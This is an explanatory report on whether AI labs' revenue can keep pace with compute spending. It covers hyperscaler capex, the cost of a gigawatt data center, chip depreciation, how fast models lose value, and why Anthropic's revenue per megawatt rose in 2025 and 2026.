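# Can AI revenue growth keep pace with compute spending, and what limits it?

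## What is being compared when AI revenue is set against compute spending?

AI companies sell the use of trained models. Making and running those models takes computing capacity, or compute. Training means producing a model, and inference means running it afterwards, usually for a paying customer. Both happen in data centers full of specialized chips. People usually measure a data center's size by the electric power it draws, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (1 GW = 1,000 MW).

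Building these sites costs far more than AI now brings in. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital expenditure forecasts of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta for 2026 and gets $720 billion to $740 billion. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends now on assets that last for years, such as chips, buildings and power equipment. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) finds that OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, were bringing in revenue at a combined rate of $105 billion a year in August 2026.

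AI revenue doesn't have to cover compute spending, the larger number, within the same year, although commentators often compare the two as if it did. The two numbers also don't describe the same companies or even the same computers.

### One dollar through the chain

Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, sort the industry into three groups that often overlap. Hardware vendors design and build chips and servers. Cloud companies own data centers and rent out the capacity. AI labs train models and sell access to them. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, which train the most capable models, and they rent most of their compute, mainly from hyperscalers and neoclouds. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and internet companies (Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle), though Meta builds mostly for its own use. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave,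 are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips.

Suppose a software firm pays Anthropic one dollar for tokens, the small units of text that a model reads or writes and by which labs price much of its use. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile that draws on the company's stock-market filing, Anthropic had revenue of $16.956 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure. So about 58 cents of the dollar goes on to Amazon, Google or another supplier of compute. In Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data center. If the cloud company made no profit, then, about 35 cents would end up with Nvidia or another hardware maker, which pays chip factories and memory suppliers out of it. (The split is rough. Cloud companies do make a profit, and Anthropic's 58 cents also pays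 for research and training.)

The lab reports one dollar of revenue, the cloud company 58 cents and the hardware maker 35 cents, so the customer's one dollar becomes $1.93 of reported revenue. If the software firm uses Claude inside its own product, what its users pay is additional revenue.

National accountants avoid this by counting only sales to final users. They get the same total by adding up each company's value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other companies. In the example, the lab adds 42 cents, the cloud company 23, and the hardware maker and its suppliers together 35, which again makes one dollar. You and Bye cite an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that removes the double counting and puts revenue for all generative AI at about $175 billion a year as of June 2026, and close to $200 billion by late August. Adding Nvidia's sales to Microsoft's and OpenAI's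 would give a much larger number than any group of customers paid.

The example omits lenders because it follows the dollar in the wrong order. In practice, the hardware maker is paid first. A cloud company or a financing vehicle buys the chips before any customer has used them, often with borrowed money, and repays the lender from the rent over the following years. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The vehicle has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip designer Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Some of the 58 cents therefore goes to lenders as interest and repayment.

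Some of the money in the chain also comes from investors rather than customers. Amazon invests in Anthropic, rents compute to it and resells Claude to its own cloud customers. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Amazon had just invested another $5 billion and committed up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic had promised to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over a decade. When Anthropic pays its cloud bill out of such an investment, Amazon books real revenue that investors, rather than users, have funded. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic owes at least $269 billion for compute to Amazon, Google and Microsoft combined, all of which resell its models. What customers pay the labs is therefore a better starting point than the AI sales that cloud companies report.

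### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Labs mostly publicize a run rate, which is recent revenue extrapolated to a full year. For a fast-growing company, the run rate is well above its revenue over the past year. Anthropic ended 2025 at a run rate of $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was $4.585 billion.

The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August, according to You and Bye. It roughly tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and then grew 3.5-fold in under eight months. Technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely even double it in a year. The combined figure is useful because part of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI. Anthropic's run rate had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. OpenAI's was a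 little over $40 billion, up from $13 billion a year before, and in early September OpenAI still said it was on track to exceed $40 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026).

The revenue gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is smaller than it looks because they book some sales differently. Both sell through cloud platforms, where the cloud company collects the customer's payment and keeps a cut. Suppose, for illustration, that a customer spends $100 and the cloud company keeps $20. Anthropic records $100 of revenue and $20 of expense, while OpenAI, for certain such sales, records $80 of revenue and the same profit. The accounting treatment depends on whether the company is a principal, which sells its own product and books the full price, or an agent, which arranges someone else's sale and books a fee. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking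 to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* predicted that regulators and large investors would look hard at how Anthropic had classified itself.

The $105 billion thus adds two revenue figures calculated differently, and would be somewhat lower if both used OpenAI's method. The difference depends on how much of Claude's revenue comes through cloud platforms and what share of it they keep. Growth rates are affected much less, as long as the share of sales through cloud platforms stays about the same.

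Anthropic's revenue growth has recently slowed. The company filed in October 2026 to list its shares and added its third-quarter accounts on November 2. Third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, compared with $11.6 billion in the second quarter and $4.7 billion in the first. Quarterly growth fell from about 144% to about 47%, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

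A rate of 144% a quarter would multiply revenue by about 35 in a year, and no company of this size could keep that up for long. At 47% the multiple is

1.47 × 1.47 × 1.47 × 1.47 ≈ 4.7.

On the quarterly figures, Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to about the rate at which OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew in 2025, which was a record at the time.

Growth may have slowed more than quarterly revenue shows, because a quarter's revenue is an average over three months and reacts late when growth changes. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October. That is 23% in about three months, which compounds to only 2.3 times a year. However, the $80 billion is Sacra's own estimate. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, noted that Anthropic left its October run rate blank in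 the November filing.

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the weak quarter mostly to temporary problems: users disliked several versions of Anthropic's Opus model, OpenAI's competing model was impressive, and demand may dip in summer. Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. If he is right about the competition, some of the lost growth went to OpenAI, and the two companies' combined revenue growth slowed less than Anthropic's. This is hard to check because OpenAI has not published comparable quarterly accounts. One quarter of results from one company is not enough to show whether the whole market has slowed.

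### What the hyperscalers spend

Fitzgerald collects the capex forecasts that the four largest spenders give with their quarterly results. For 2026 they have moved as follows, in billions of dollars:

| Company | Forecast in January 2026 | Forecast in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 170 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
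| Total | 640 or more | 720–740 |

In the third quarter alone, the four spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October because other companies delivered capacity late, not because its plans changed. These totals exclude Oracle. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) included it and, in June, extrapolated the trend to $770 billion for 2026.

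The companies have not yet given spending totals for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars between them, and Epoch AI's trend for the larger group also passes a trillion. Alphabet had already signed $924 billion of future purchase commitments by the end of September, so a rise next year would not be surprising.

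These totals imperfectly measure spending on AI compute. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in the third quarter, and much of the rest presumably went into warehouses and delivery. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explained that part of the money pays for future capacity and the upkeep of existing systems. The totals also leave out some spending. Meta is putting up only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas, and it will lease the sites from 2028 and 2029. The other 80% won't show up in Meta's capex, although Meta will pay to use the buildings.

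### Three comparisons that people confuse

The narrowest comparison sets a lab's revenue against its own compute bill. Anthropic earned $1.72 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, down from $2.08 in the second. The company attributes the decline mainly to $5 billion of capacity it rented at short notice, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts. OpenAI probably spends more on compute than it earns. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at roughly $50 billion, while its annualized revenue reached only about $40 billion in the summer. The two labs book cloud sales differently, which makes OpenAI's revenue look smaller relative to its compute bill and Anthropic's look larger. The bills also include research and training as well as inference for customers, so a lab can spend more on compute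 than it earns and still make money on every customer it serves.

A wider comparison takes all AI revenue and the yearly cost of all AI compute. This would show whether AI as a whole pays its way, and nobody has good numbers for it. The yearly cost of a data center has three parts:

yearly cost = purchase price ÷ years of use + power, staff and upkeep + the return that lenders and shareholders require.

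Each part is uncertain, especially the years of use. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that better chips may make old ones obsolete early, although owners can move older chips to less demanding work. Revenue is also hard to measure. Epoch AI finds that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the frontier labs. Google and Meta use much of it in their own products, where the benefit appears as advertising revenue, and the hyperscalers don't report AI income separately from the rest of their cloud business. Comparing the labs' $105 billion with the cost of all AI chips would therefore leave out any revenue from chips the labs don't use.

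The widely reported comparison sets this year's revenue of $105 billion against this year's capex of about $730 billion, or $1 of revenue for every $7 of spending. It has the same mismatch of scope, as well as a mismatch in timing.

Alphabet's results show how much a quarter's spending can exceed the yearly cost of the assets it buys. The company spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter, nearly all of it on technical infrastructure. About 65% of the infrastructure money went into servers and networking equipment, which Alphabet expects to use for six years, and 35% into data centers, which last seven to 40 years. If the whole sum is counted as infrastructure, the servers and networking equipment cost $33.4 billion, or about $5.6 billion a year over six years. The data centers add $0.4 billion to $2.6 billion a year, depending on how long they last. The total yearly charge is therefore $6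 billion to $8 billion, before power and financing. If the servers were worth running for only three years, the charge would rise to $12 billion to $14 billion, still far below the $51 billion spent.

Rapid growth widens the gap between capex and depreciation. If a company doubles its capex every year and writes it off evenly over six years, its charge in any year is one sixth of the total capex from that year and the previous five. Because each earlier year's capex was half the next year's, that charge is only about a third of the current year's capex. If capex were constant instead, the yearly charge would equal yearly spending after six years. So the faster an industry builds, the worse its revenue looks next to its capex, even if every finished data center is profitable.

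### Covering the cost and funding the next round

Still, someone has to provide the cash for capex in the year the bills arrive, so comparing revenue with capex is useful. Asking whether AI revenue can keep pace with compute spending means asking both whether revenue can cover the yearly cost of the compute in use and whether it can fund the next, larger round of building.

A company's revenue can cover the compute it uses now but fall short of what it has committed to spend on compute. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and non-cash charitable charges, was 15% in the third quarter, so its customers more or less paid for the compute it used. (By standard accounting it had an operating loss of $567 million, after $2 billion of those charitable charges.) But it has signed compute contracts and leases worth about $895 billion, of which $69.8 billion falls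 due in the twelve months after September. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would total $67.8 billion over a year, slightly less than those commitments even before salaries.

The hyperscalers face the same pressure on a larger scale. Fitzgerald calculates that trailing twelve-month free cash flow (the cash left after capex) at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year. In the third quarter it was negative at all of them except Microsoft. Unless revenue rises very quickly, they will have to fund more of their building with debt.

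If total generative AI revenue tripled from its mid-2026 level of $175 billion to $200 billion a year, it would reach $525 billion to $600 billion a year by mid-2027, when the hyperscalers may be spending $1 trillion a year. If other labs passed on 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, the companies that own the data centers would receive only about $300 billion to $350 billion of that revenue.

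## How much must a gigawatt of AI computing earn to pay for itself?

A gigawatt of AI computing costs roughly $40 billion to build and a little under $1 billion a year to run, so most of its revenue has to go to the people who paid for the buildings and chips. How much they need each year depends mainly on how long the chips keep their value. If the chips last five years, that comes to about $9 billion a year. A lab that keeps much of its compute for research has to earn well over twice as much per gigawatt on the compute that serves customers.

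### What $40 billion buys

Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. Power accounts for about $0.6 billion of the running cost, assuming electricity at 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Doubling the power price would add about $0.6 billion a year, which is small compared with the price of the chips.

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates a cost of $41 billion per gigawatt by scaling up from a 200-megawatt campus that costs $8.2 billion. The buildings cost $2.2 billion, substations and grid connections $0.4 billion, and computing equipment $5.6 billion, about two-thirds of the total. Most of the equipment cost is for about 1,170 racks of Nvidia chips at about $4 million each. Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft calculated the same $5.6 billion differently, with AI chips using 70% of the campus's capacity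 at $40 million per megawatt.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a higher estimate in October 2026 of about $50 billion per gigawatt, including the site, power supply, construction, computing, storage and cooling (EconoTimes, *Huang Says Telecom Infrastructure Could Support Distributed AI Networks*, 2026). In June he had said a gigawatt cost $50 billion to $60 billion and would "soon" cost $80 billion to $100 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

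The estimates differ partly because they define a gigawatt differently. Epoch AI's $38 billion is the cost per gigawatt of power for the computing equipment alone. Van Nieuwerburgh counts all the power the site draws, including cooling, so only 166.7 megawatts of his 200-megawatt campus are for computers. Per gigawatt of computing equipment, his estimate is $49 billion, almost the same as Huang's. The definition can make an even bigger difference. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covers individual sites, the typical cost is $44 billion per gigawatt of server power but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power.

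Component prices also change quickly. In June 2026 the research firm Bernstein estimated $47.3 billion per gigawatt for sites with Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest system, and $40.5 billion for the previous generation, Blackwell. 卜, in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, attributes much of Bernstein's high rack price to memory, because the analysts expected the price of the fast memory attached to AI chips to rise from about $17 per gigabyte to $53 by 2027. By October Bernstein had changed its assumptions about memory prices and storage, and its estimates ranged from $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion per gigawatt, according to 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). Nvidia's system was at the top of that range and OpenAI's own chip, Jalapeno, was near the bottom.

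News reports often give a price for a gigawatt without saying what it covers. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) shows how the same gigawatt could appear as $10 billion (the buildings, or one year's cost to the lab), $30 billion (the computing hardware), $45 billion (hardware and buildings) or $60 billion (a five-year rental contract).

The calculations below use Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion per gigawatt of total site power.

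### From purchase price to yearly cost

The standard way to include the return that lenders and shareholders require in the yearly cost is the capital recovery factor:

capital recovery factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly return that investors require (0.08 for 8%), and n is the number of years the asset earns money. The term (1 + r)^−n is today's value of one dollar received n years from now. Multiplying the purchase price by the factor gives the fixed yearly payment that repays the price with interest over n years, as with a mortgage.

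Suppose investors want 8%, the computing equipment lasts five years, and the buildings and power supply last 20. The factor is 0.2505 for the equipment and 0.1019 for the rest. If exactly two-thirds of the $41 billion is equipment, the yearly cost is

- computing equipment: $27.3 billion × 0.2505 = $6.8 billion
- buildings and power supply: $13.7 billion × 0.1019 = $1.4 billion
- running costs, from Epoch AI: $0.9 billion

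or $9.1 billion in total, which is $9.1 million per megawatt. If the equipment lasts only three years, its factor rises to 0.388 and its yearly cost to $10.6 billion, which makes the total $12.9 billion.

The interest rate affects the total much less than chip life does. With five-year equipment, raising the rate from 8% to 12% brings the total to $10.3 billion. Shortening chip life by two years raises the total about three times as much as that rate increase does.

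Epoch AI's own model gives $8.5 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment. That figure likewise rises to about $13 million if the equipment lasts three years and falls to about $7 million if it lasts seven. Bernstein's June figures, $7.9 billion a year of depreciation and $1.3 billion of electricity, add up to almost the same total as the worked example. The match is partly luck. Bernstein spread the whole $47.3 billion over six years, which is too short for the buildings and raises the annual cost, but it left out investors' return, which lowers it.

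Labs that rent compute for several years usually pay $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year. The five-year contracts in *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute* work out at $11 million to $13 million. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives a somewhat wider range for contracts of five years or more, from $10 million to just under $20 million. That is between a quarter and just under half of the $40 million that Huang quotes, which is a price for deals of three to six months.

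An owner with costs of $9.1 million earns more than the 8% already in the calculation anywhere in the usual range of rents, while one with costs of $12.9 million does so only near the top. Ignoring interest, a megawatt that cost $41 million and rents for $10 million to $15 million a year pays back its price in 2.9 to 4.5 years, which is uncomfortably close to the disputed lifetimes.

### How long do AI chips keep their value?

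The chips last long enough. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) points out that Google's cloud rented out Nvidia's P100 chip until nine years after its launch, and that Microsoft's retired the later V100 after eight. Both companies retired the chips for reasons other than failure. A widely quoted failure rate of 9% a year comes from a training run at Meta, which faulty chips and memory interrupted at an annual rate of about nine times per hundred chips. Most such faults need only a restart. At a US research cluster that counted replacements, the rate was under 1% a year, although this figure is based on only six replaced cards.

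A chip that still works can earn very little. According to Bernstein, a Vera Rubin rack does 3.5 times as much low-precision arithmetic as a Blackwell rack, though it also draws more power. Once customers can rent the newer rack, they will pay less for an hour on the older one. If electricity connections are scarce, an owner may do best to scrap working chips and use their power for better ones. This is the reasoning of sceptics who argue that chips have a useful life of three years.

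Company accounts mostly assume a longer useful life. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) lists six years for servers at Microsoft, Alphabet and CoreWeave and five and a half at Meta. In 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers to five years, citing the pace of progress in AI. These companies have a reason to prefer longer lives, which reduce the yearly depreciation charge and raise reported profit.

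Lenders don't share that motive, and CoreWeave's lenders also agreed to six years. According to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the loan terms write the chips down to zero in equal annual amounts. This is decent evidence that six years isn't only an accounting trick. But lenders also rely on the rent a tenant has promised to pay, so they can accept a six-year schedule without being sure what a six-year-old chip will sell for.

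The better test is what a chip earns after its first rental contract ends. Resale prices are of little use because the credit agreements at CoreWeave and two other neoclouds forbid selling the servers in the ordinary course of business. Cape Fear Advisors argues that the renewal price has to lie between two limits, which are far apart. The owner will accept almost anything above the cost of leaving the rack switched off, and the customer won't pay more than it would spend to produce the same computing itself.

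So far, the rental market supports both sides. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74, a chip rented for every hour of the year brings in $24,000. If each chip draws about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, that is $16 million per megawatt a year, slightly above the usual range for new compute on long contracts. Such prices are hard to reconcile with the view that chips are nearly worthless after three years.

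But the October price may not last. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply of Nvidia servers. Old chips rent well when compute of any kind is scarce, but nobody has yet seen what this generation earns in a prolonged glut.

Carpinelli and colleagues think worries about short chip lives may be overstated because data centers pay for themselves so quickly. They calculate that a rack of recent Nvidia chips costs $4.5 million, including its share of the building, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year at the big clouds' list prices, so it pays for itself in about a year. At those prices, chips that lasted only three years would still earn back their cost. However, a lab that rents a gigawatt for five years pays far less than the list price, and at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt,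 the payback period is three to four times as long.

The choice between three years and six also ignores how the rent changes over time. Zeoli argues that chips earn disproportionately more in their early years, and that no hyperscaler's depreciation schedule reflects this. The capital recovery factor has the same weakness, because it assumes equal payments. If the rent for the equipment instead falls by 20% a year over its five years, the owner must collect $9.9 billion for it in the first year, rather than $6.8 billion, to earn the same 8%. The whole gigawatt must then bring in about $12.1 billion that year. By the fifth year, the equipment earns only $4 billion. A fixed-price contract shifts the risk of falling rents from the owner to the lab, which could end up paying the old price for old chips while its rivals rent new ones.

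### Models lose value faster than chips

A lab also has to keep replacing the models it runs on those chips. Zhang and colleagues used weekly data from OpenRouter to measure how quickly models lose their share of revenue. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers can switch between models from nearly every lab by changing one line of text. The median frontier model lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period, and their central estimate for the loss over a full year is 96%. Newer models from rival developers took about four-fifths of the lost share, and price cuts played almost no part in the loss.

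These figures measure share of a market that was growing extremely fast, so revenue fell much less than share did. Among models still on sale a year later, the median earned only 8% less on OpenRouter than at the start. But OpenRouter's revenue has grown faster than the big labs'. If the market had grown only as fast as OpenAI's or Anthropic's total revenue, the median model would have lost 67% to 78% of its revenue.

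OpenRouter's customers are also unusually quick to switch. Large companies with negotiated contracts, which mostly don't appear in the data, probably move more slowly. The rate varies a lot by use. A frontier model's share halved in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but didn't fall in translation. Programming makes up half of the traffic that OpenRouter classifies, so it dominates the average.

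Even if the true rate for a typical lab is half as fast, a model has only months to pay for itself. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a frontier model with a 60% margin on its sales must reach a yearly revenue rate of 2.6 to 3.1 times its development cost within about a month of launch. A model that cost $1 billion to develop would need roughly $3 billion in yearly revenue.

It can make sense to train a model that doesn't repay its own cost, because data, methods and partly trained models go into the next version, and a lead in capability shrinks by only about 40% to 50% a year. But in the demand model that Zhang and colleagues estimate, a developer that stopped releasing new models would lose almost 90% of its market share in a year.

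### Paying for research compute

For the break-even calculation, this means that research compute is mostly a recurring cost of staying in business. Its bill has to come out of what the rest of the compute earns:

required revenue per inference megawatt = yearly cost per megawatt ÷ inference share

The inference share is the fraction of a lab's compute that serves customers. If it is 40%, a fleet that costs $9.1 million per megawatt a year must earn about $23 million a year ($9.1 million ÷ 0.4) from each megawatt used for inference to break even. The table gives the same calculation for other shares and costs, in millions of dollars a year.

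| Inference share | Fleet costs 9.1 (chips last five years) | Fleet costs 12.9 (chips last three years) | Lab pays rent of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| 60% | 15 | 22 | 25 |
| 40% | 23 | 32 | 38 |

These amounts cover only compute, not salaries, sales costs or the cut that cloud platforms keep. Anthropic's revenue covered its whole compute bill, including compute for research, in the third quarter of 2026.

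A growing lab can reasonably ask shareholders to fund some of its research, on the grounds that research is an investment and this year's customers shouldn't have to pay for next year's models. But Zhang and colleagues estimate that at least three-quarters of what developers spend on model versions in a year goes to replacing versions that competition has made obsolete. The case for outside funding is much stronger for the rest, and for work that carries over into later models.

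### Estimates for the whole industry

Estimates of the total revenue AI needs usually start from chip sales or capital spending rather than the cost of a gigawatt. The best-known early one is *AI's $600B Question*, which David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital published in June 2024. Cahn expected Nvidia's data center sales to reach an annual rate of $150 billion by the end of 2024. He doubled that figure because chips made up about half the cost of a data center, then doubled it again to give the chips' users a 50% gross margin.

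Both doublings look reasonable today, given Epoch AI's 60% share for servers and the 58 cents of each revenue dollar that Anthropic spent on compute. The $600 billion is the revenue required to pay for one year's chips over their whole working life, or $120 billion a year if the chips last five years. The industry needs $600 billion every year only after companies have bought the same amount for five years running, because five years' worth of chips are then working at once.

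The consulting firm Bain (2025) expected the world to need 200 gigawatts of computing by 2030, with the data centers costing about $500 billion a year to build. It estimated that cloud companies can sustain capex of about a quarter of their revenue, so this spending would require $2 trillion of revenue a year. Bain calculated that revenue would fall $800 billion a year short even if companies moved all their on-premises computing to the cloud and reinvested the roughly 20% that AI might save them on sales, marketing, customer support and research.

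The step from $500 billion to $2 trillion is the weak one. A ratio of one to four describes cloud companies that sell software, storage and support along with computing, and nothing makes it hold for a business that mostly rents out AI chips. The cost of a gigawatt allows a more direct calculation. With the lifetimes used above, keeping one gigawatt in service takes

$27.3 billion ÷ 5 + $13.7 billion ÷ 20 ≈ $6.15 billion

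a year in replacements. Spending $500 billion a year would therefore sustain about 81 gigawatts indefinitely. At $9.1 billion each, the owners of those 81 gigawatts would have to collect about $740 billion a year. If labs were the only tenants and passed on 58 cents of each dollar, as Anthropic did, their customers would have to pay about $1.3 trillion. That's a huge sum, but a third less than Bain's.

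Bain's total may still be about right, for a different reason. If the world had 200 gigawatts of AI computing in 2030, its owners would need to earn $1.8 trillion a year, at $9.1 billion per gigawatt. But Bain's capital spending figure of $500 billion a year would buy only about 12 gigawatts of new capacity annually at $41 billion per gigawatt, or 61 gigawatts in five years. That is too little to meet Bain's own forecast of demand, unless much of the 200 gigawatts consists of cheaper or existing data centers.

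The $800 billion shortfall depends on that $2 trillion and on a narrow list of revenue sources. Bain's list leaves out new products, consumer subscriptions and extra advertising income, though Bain says innovation could supply part of the missing revenue. But Bain also makes the generous assumption that companies would hand over everything AI saves them. The shortfall is best read as a measure of how far existing budgets would stretch, rather than as a forecast of losses.

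Capex has since overtaken Bain's scenario. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that the five hyperscalers spent more than $400 billion in 2025 and that projections for 2026 exceed $800 billion. At Bain's ratio, $800 billion of capex would require $3.2 trillion of revenue. As an upper limit, if all $800 billion went into AI sites at $41 billion per gigawatt, it would buy about 19.5 gigawatts, which would have to earn their owners about $180 billion a year. If labs rented all of this capacity and paid the owners 58 cents of each dollar of revenue, they would need about $310 billion a year in additional revenue to pay for one year's construction. Total generative AI revenue was running at close to $200 billion a year in late August.

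## Why did revenue per megawatt rise so fast in 2025 and 2026?

At the end of 2025, Anthropic's annual revenue was roughly $6 million per megawatt of computing capacity. By the end of July 2026 it was about $22 million, well above the $10 million to $15 million a year that labs usually pay for a megawatt. OpenAI's figure rose much less, from about $10 million to perhaps $12 million. These figures are revenue divided by all of a lab's capacity, including what it uses for research, and the capacity numbers are partly guesses. The widely quoted $50 million per megawatt makes sense only if it counts just the compute that serves customers.

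Revenue per megawatt is the product of three factors:

revenue per megawatt = tokens a busy megawatt processes in a year × average price per token × fraction of capacity busy with paid work

The last factor depends on how much compute a lab assigns to customers and how much of the time that compute is in use. 22V Research (2026) assumed that Anthropic's customers get 50% of capacity in 2026 and that utilization is 60%, so about 30% of total capacity earns revenue at a typical moment.

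### More tokens from each megawatt

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, runs a public benchmark of inference speed called InferenceX. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) gives the benchmark's results for DeepSeek R1, a model anyone can download, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request. On Nvidia's B300 chip, a basic setup handled about 1,000 tokens per second per chip. Better software raised that to about 8,000 and then 14,000 on the same hardware.

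The first jump came from two changes in how operators run DeepSeek R1. The model consists of many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Operators spread the experts over many chips, so each chip holds fewer of them and can serve more requests at once. They also use one group of chips to read prompts and another to write answers, because the two jobs strain different parts of the hardware. The second jump came from multi-token prediction, in which the model drafts several tokens ahead and checks them together instead of producing them one by one.

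Newer hardware also helps. With software tuned for both, Nvidia's GB300 system had about 17 times the throughput of the H100 when both used 8-bit numbers. The GB300 can also use 4-bit numbers, which the H100 doesn't natively support, and this raised the ratio to 32. Owning and running a GB300 costs about 70% more per chip, so the cost per token fell by a factor of 10 to 19. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts server power at 1,944 watts per GB300 and 1,275 watts per H100, so the GB300's throughput per megawatt is about 11 to 21 times the H100's.

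The labs' own gains were almost certainly smaller. The 14-fold software gain compares a tuned setup with an untuned one, and a company that spends billions on inference was presumably not running the untuned one in 2025. Frontier models are probably also much larger than DeepSeek R1. *I'm guessing Opus 4.8 to be based on the same pretrain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guesses that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 uses 650 billion parameters for each token, compared with about 50 billion for most open-weight models. A model that size may respond differently to every one of these techniques, and 4-bit arithmetic may cost it some accuracy. (It could also gain more from the GB300, which links 72 chips closely enough to hold a very large model.)

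Labs also keep their old chips. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, an interview from August 2026, SemiAnalysis's founder Dylan Patel said that the chips now going into data centers deliver three to five times the performance per watt of the previous generation. Suppose Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025 and added 1.6 GW of chips four times as productive by July. The average output per megawatt would then have risen by a factor of

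(1.4 × 1 + 1.6 × 4) ÷ 3.0 = 2.6.

That would account for most of the 3.4-fold rise in Anthropic's revenue per megawatt, as long as prices held up. But not all the added chips were new. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Anthropic rented all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which mostly contains H100-generation chips. These older chips deliver less computing per megawatt, though software gains would help offset the difference.

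### How the average price could rise after a price cut

In late November 2025 Anthropic cut the price of Opus, then its top model, by two-thirds, from $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4.1 to $5 and $25 for Opus 4.5. Nishball and colleagues nevertheless think Anthropic's average revenue per token rose, because most usage moved from the cheaper Sonnet model to Opus.

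This explanation works only if few customers had been using Opus before the price cut. Sonnet's input price was $3. Suppose Opus handled a fraction *a* of input tokens before the cut and *b* after it, with Sonnet handling the rest. The average list price for input then went from 3 + 12*a* dollars to 3 + 2*b* dollars, which is an increase only if *b* was more than six times *a*. A move from 5% to 60% would have raised the average from $3.60 to $4.20. If Opus had started at 20%, no shift could have made up for the cut. A small starting share is plausible because Opus cost five times as much as Sonnet.

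Nishball and colleagues also write that the average price per token has fallen dramatically. Both statements can be true because coding agents changed the kind of tokens that customers buy. A coding agent uses a model to carry out a software task in many steps, such as reading a file, editing it and running a test. At each step it sends the model the record of the job so far, most of which the model has already processed. The provider can cache the intermediate results of that processing and load them instead of computing them again. Anthropic charged $0.50 per million tokens for cached input on Opus, a tenth of the normal price.

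SemiAnalysis's own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, involves about 300 input tokens for every output token, and more than 90% of the input comes from the cache. At 91%, the average price per million tokens is

(273 × $0.50 + 27 × $5 + 1 × $25) ÷ 301 ≈ $0.99,

which matches the firm's estimate for Opus 4.7. For comparison, a request with eight input tokens per output token and no caching would average $7.22 at the same list prices.

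So agents can cut the average price per token to a seventh without any change in list prices. Revenue per megawatt doesn't fall with it, because a cached token takes very little computing and a megawatt can process many more of them. Revenue per megawatt depends on the price of a token relative to the computing it needs, so a shift from Sonnet to Opus raises it only if the gap in price is larger than the gap in serving cost.

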